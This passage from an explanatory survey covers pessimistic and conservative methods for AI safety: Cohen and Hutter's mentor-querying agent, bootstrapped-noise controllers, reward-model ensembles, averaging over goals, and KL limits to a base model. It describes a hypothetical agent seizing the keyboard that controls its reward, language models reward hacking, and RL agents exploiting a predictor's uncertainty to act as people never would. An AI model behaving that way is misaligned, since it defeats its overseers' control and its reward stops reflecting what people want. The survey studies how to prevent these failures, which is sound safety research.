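The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, below a certain level of computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, observations cannot favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model among those it considers, so an action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another action or asks the mentor.

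Designers need only a limit on the complexity of the computation required to recognize the event. They don't have to describe the event or even think of it, so the result covers catastrophes nobody foresaw, provided the mentor doesn't cause them.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking falls toward zero. The agent doesn't have to copy the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

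In a forum post of the same name, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), illustrates why pessimism could prevent a takeover. In his example, an agent is unsure whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. If it believed only the second, it might seize control of the keyboard. If it considers both possibilities and plans for whichever would give it less reward, it does better to satisfy the operators, who will then press the right keys.

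#### What it costs

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If *w* is one in a million, the agent needs a β of 0.99999999 to be 99% certain of not causing E. More complex events generally have a smaller *w*, so they require an even higher β. The guarantee covers actions that cause E immediately. An action that leads to E years later counts as a separate event, which may be too complex for the guarantee to cover.

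The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it avoids being the first to cure a disease just as it avoids being the first to start a plague. According to the post, an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than its mentor. In a comment there, Rohin Shah compares this to a problem with impact measures, which is that a method that uses no information about human values may be unable to rule out every catastrophe and still be useful. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

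The proofs assume that the true world is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make the list long enough for this to be a mild assumption, but then no computer could carry out the calculations. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary, a second system that searches for a simple model consistent with past observations in which the agent's plan turns out badly. It is an open question whether the guarantees would still hold under such an approximation.

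### Treating estimation error as noise

Engineers can apply the same idea on a smaller scale, with uncertainty they measure from data. In *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, Gravell and Summers (2020) consider a controller for the earlier repeated problem, where the next period's gap is Ax + Bu plus a random shock. A and B are constant, but the controller must estimate them from a short record.

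Their method estimates A and B by least squares and then uses a bootstrap to measure how reliable the estimates are. The bootstrap simulates many records like the real one from the estimated model, estimates A and B again from each, and calculates how much the results vary. The method then designs the controller as if A and B varied randomly from step to step by that much. A number γ scales the added variance. At γ = 0 the controller is certainty-equivalent, and a larger γ gives the uncertainty more weight. If the variance exceeds the uncertainty threshold, the method reduces it until a solution exists.

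The benefit comes from the rare cases where an estimate is very bad. Suppose A and B are both 1, but the estimate of B is 0.1. With no penalty for moving the controls, a certainty-equivalent controller moves them 10 units for each unit of the gap, so the gap becomes nine times larger and changes sign at every step. If the bootstrap variance for B is 0.25, a controller that accounts for it moves them 0.1/(0.01 + 0.25), or 0.38 units, and the gap shrinks by 38% at every step.

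Gravell and Summers compared both controllers in 100,000 simulated runs of 200 steps, with A and B equal to 1 and no penalty for using the controls. Both controllers received the same estimates at each step. Regret was the extra loss compared with a controller that knew A and B.

| Runs compared | How long the cautious controller's regret was many orders of magnitude lower |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile of regret | until about step 20 |
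| 99th percentile | until about step 40 |
| 99.9th percentile | until about step 80 |

The cautious controller's average regret was also much lower. Later the estimates improved, the added noise shrank, and the two controllers performed almost equally. Unlike a fixed impact penalty, this kind of caution fades as the agent learns.

The experiment used γ = 1, so the controller assumed as much uncertainty as the data implied. The experiment therefore supports taking measured uncertainty into account, but not exaggerating it. Gravell and Summers caution that these results come from a single system. In preliminary tests on larger systems, the benefit was sometimes unclear, especially early on, when the estimates were very uncertain. *Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2022) extends the method to controllers that see only a system's outputs instead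 of its full state.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

The agent's uncertainty about its objective can also come from data. Companies often train a language model against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The language model may then learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble, or group of reward models trained separately, may reveal such answers, because the models are likely to disagree about them. The training score could be

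average score − κ × standard deviation of the scores

where κ sets the degree of pessimism. A more pessimistic version uses the lowest score in the group.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarizes the early results. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues, in studies first published in 2023, found that ensembles often reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles worked better when their models already differed before learning from human preferences, but that every model in an ensemble could still make the same mistake. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

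*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten scoring layers to one small language model and trained them in the same way. The layers still scored the same answers differently, and the paper concludes that this reflects real differences in what they had learned. However, all ten layers depend on the same underlying network and would share its mistakes. *PIRA* (2025) describes ensembles as giving partial protection, and many newer uncertainty-based methods as hard to apply in practice.

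#### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab explain why disagreement among models reflects only part of their error. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance C, and a part of its own, with variance U. For J models, the error of the average score has variance C + U/J, while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores, is U(J − 1)/J. The table shows both for five models.

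| Shared error (C) | Separate error (U) | Disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The models within each of the first two groups disagree by the same amount, but the second group has six times the error variance. The third group shows no disagreement and is still unreliable. Adding models reduces only their separate errors, not the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared errors from the scores alone, so a pessimistic agent needs an outside check, such as a program that verifies answers. Another AI judge is less useful because its own errors look the same as errors the whole group shares.

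Search makes this worse, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. If the system produces K answers and picks the one with the highest average score, that score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most √(2v·ln K) on average, where *v* is the error variance of the average score. This assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution and that the scores do not overstate quality on average. For the second group in the table, the limit rises from 2.4 with 10 answers to 4.1 with 1,000. Averaging the scores of infinitely many such models would lower the limit for 1,000 answers only to 3.7.

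#### Recent uses of pessimism

Researchers continue to use both kinds of pessimism. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains a language model on the lowest reward in an ensemble. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking lists of items, subtracts only 0.01 standard deviations from the average score. A penalty this small can decide only between lists with almost equal scores. According to the paper, its comparison of complete systems with and without an ensemble does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

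Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training can backfire. They first trained three copies of a language model on human preferences, with different penalties for departing from the original model. They then trained each copy further against an ensemble of three reward models and measured how far its score rose above its real performance on math problems. Summed over the training run, this excess was 31 for the least conservative copy, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most conservative.

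The evidence for this is weak. Three results would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The more conservative copies also had a stronger penalty in the second phase, so the first phase may not explain the difference. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training made the answers less varied and moved them away from the reward models' training data. But the three copies' outputs were almost equally unpredictable after the first phase, and the most conservative copy's answers were closest to that data. The study is a reason to test whether early caution lasts through later training, but it does not show that caution causes reward hacking.

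### Averaging over goals under strong optimization

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An agent that is unsure of its goal could maximize the average of all the goals it finds plausible. Whether this avoids the problem is disputed and depends on how hard the agent searches.

Suppose three goals are equally probable. A familiar plan scores 10 on each. An unusual plan scores 40 on the first two and much lower on the third.

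| Unusual plan's score on the third goal | Its average score | Choice without asking | Gain from asking which goal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −6.7 | Familiar plan | 20 |
| 0 | 26.7 | Unusual plan | 3.3 |

Defenders of averaging are thinking of the first row. If a plan scores very badly under a single plausible goal, its average can fall enough to stop it, and the agent has a strong reason to ask. The best plan should then be one that scores well under many different goals.

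In the second row, the plan's scores on two goals outweigh its score on the third. Asking gains the agent only 3.3 points, so it goes ahead if the drawbacks of asking are greater than that or if nobody can answer. A more powerful search makes such plans easier to find. If it found one that scored 400 on each of the first two goals, even a score of −100 on the third would leave an average of 233. Familiar plans tend to score similarly on all the plausible goals, while unfamiliar plans' scores differ more, so the highest averages are likely to be among the unfamiliar plans.

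A defender can reply that this is a good gamble if the probabilities are right. The question is then whether they are right for the plans that a strong search finds. The agent has the least evidence about unfamiliar plans, and the search tends to select those whose scores are mistakenly high. A well-calibrated agent would allow for this by moving its estimates toward the average, as in the correction for the optimizer's curse. That works only if the agent knows how unreliable its estimates are, and it doesn't help if the true goal is missing from the list.

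Other rules protect the outvoted goal. If scores can't be negative, an agent can maximize their product, which is 1,000 for the familiar plan and zero for an unusual plan that scores 40, 40 and 0. A worst-case agent would also choose the familiar plan. Both rules depend on where each goal's zero point is set, so they reintroduce the problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

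An agent could stay close to what a trusted person would do instead of choosing more carefully among unfamiliar plans. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from, say, the best 10% of the actions that a trusted policy might take. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that policy.

Developers of language models commonly use a different limit. They train a base model to predict what people write, then train an agent from it to earn reward, with a penalty on the agent's KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how much evidence, on average, the agent's actions would give an observer that they came from the agent and not from the base model. The penalty is infinite if the agent would ever do something the base model would never do.

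*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping an agent close to a base model can fail as a safeguard when the base model only predicts what trusted people would do. A good Bayesian predictor can't be certain what people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. An agent trained for reward can seek out those actions. If the predictor gives a 1% probability to an action people would never take, an agent that always takes it has a KL divergence of only about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) from the predictor but an infinite divergence from the people.

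More training data helps surprisingly little, because simple but unprecedented situations keep arising. A predictor that considers many possibilities is also especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior, and Cohen and colleagues argue that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple. Here the predictor's uncertainty makes the agent less conservative, because the agent treats anything the predictor has not ruled out as permitted.

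Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model for reward under a strict limit on its total divergence from the base model. The model used much of the allowed divergence early on to switch to a simple pattern of behavior that people would rarely show, and could then continue the pattern with little further divergence. An automated judge preferred the base model's behavior in 85% to 89% of comparisons. The trained model did nothing dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure their theory predicts. The theory describes an ideal predictor that no computer could run.

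#### Doing only what people surely might do

Their remedy is to make the predictor pessimistic. It uses several plausible models of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model predicts that a driver will brake with 90% probability and swerve with 10%, and another predicts 60% and 40%, the pessimistic predictor assigns 60% to braking and 10% to swerving.

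| Action | First model | Second model | Pessimistic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Swerve | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 30% |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 70%, so the agent asks for help with the remaining 30% probability. If the correct model of the driver is among those it considers, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the driver would. An agent that stays within a given divergence from this predictor is therefore at least as close to the driver as it is to the predictor. When the models disagree, the agent asks for help, whereas an ordinary predictor would average them and leave room for actions the driver would never take.

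The predictor may ask often at first, but in the ideal version the probability of asking falls toward zero. Staying close to human behavior could also prevent an agent from becoming much more capable than people. The greatest obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble could stand in for the full set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. If every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake about what people would do, the agent has no reason to ask.
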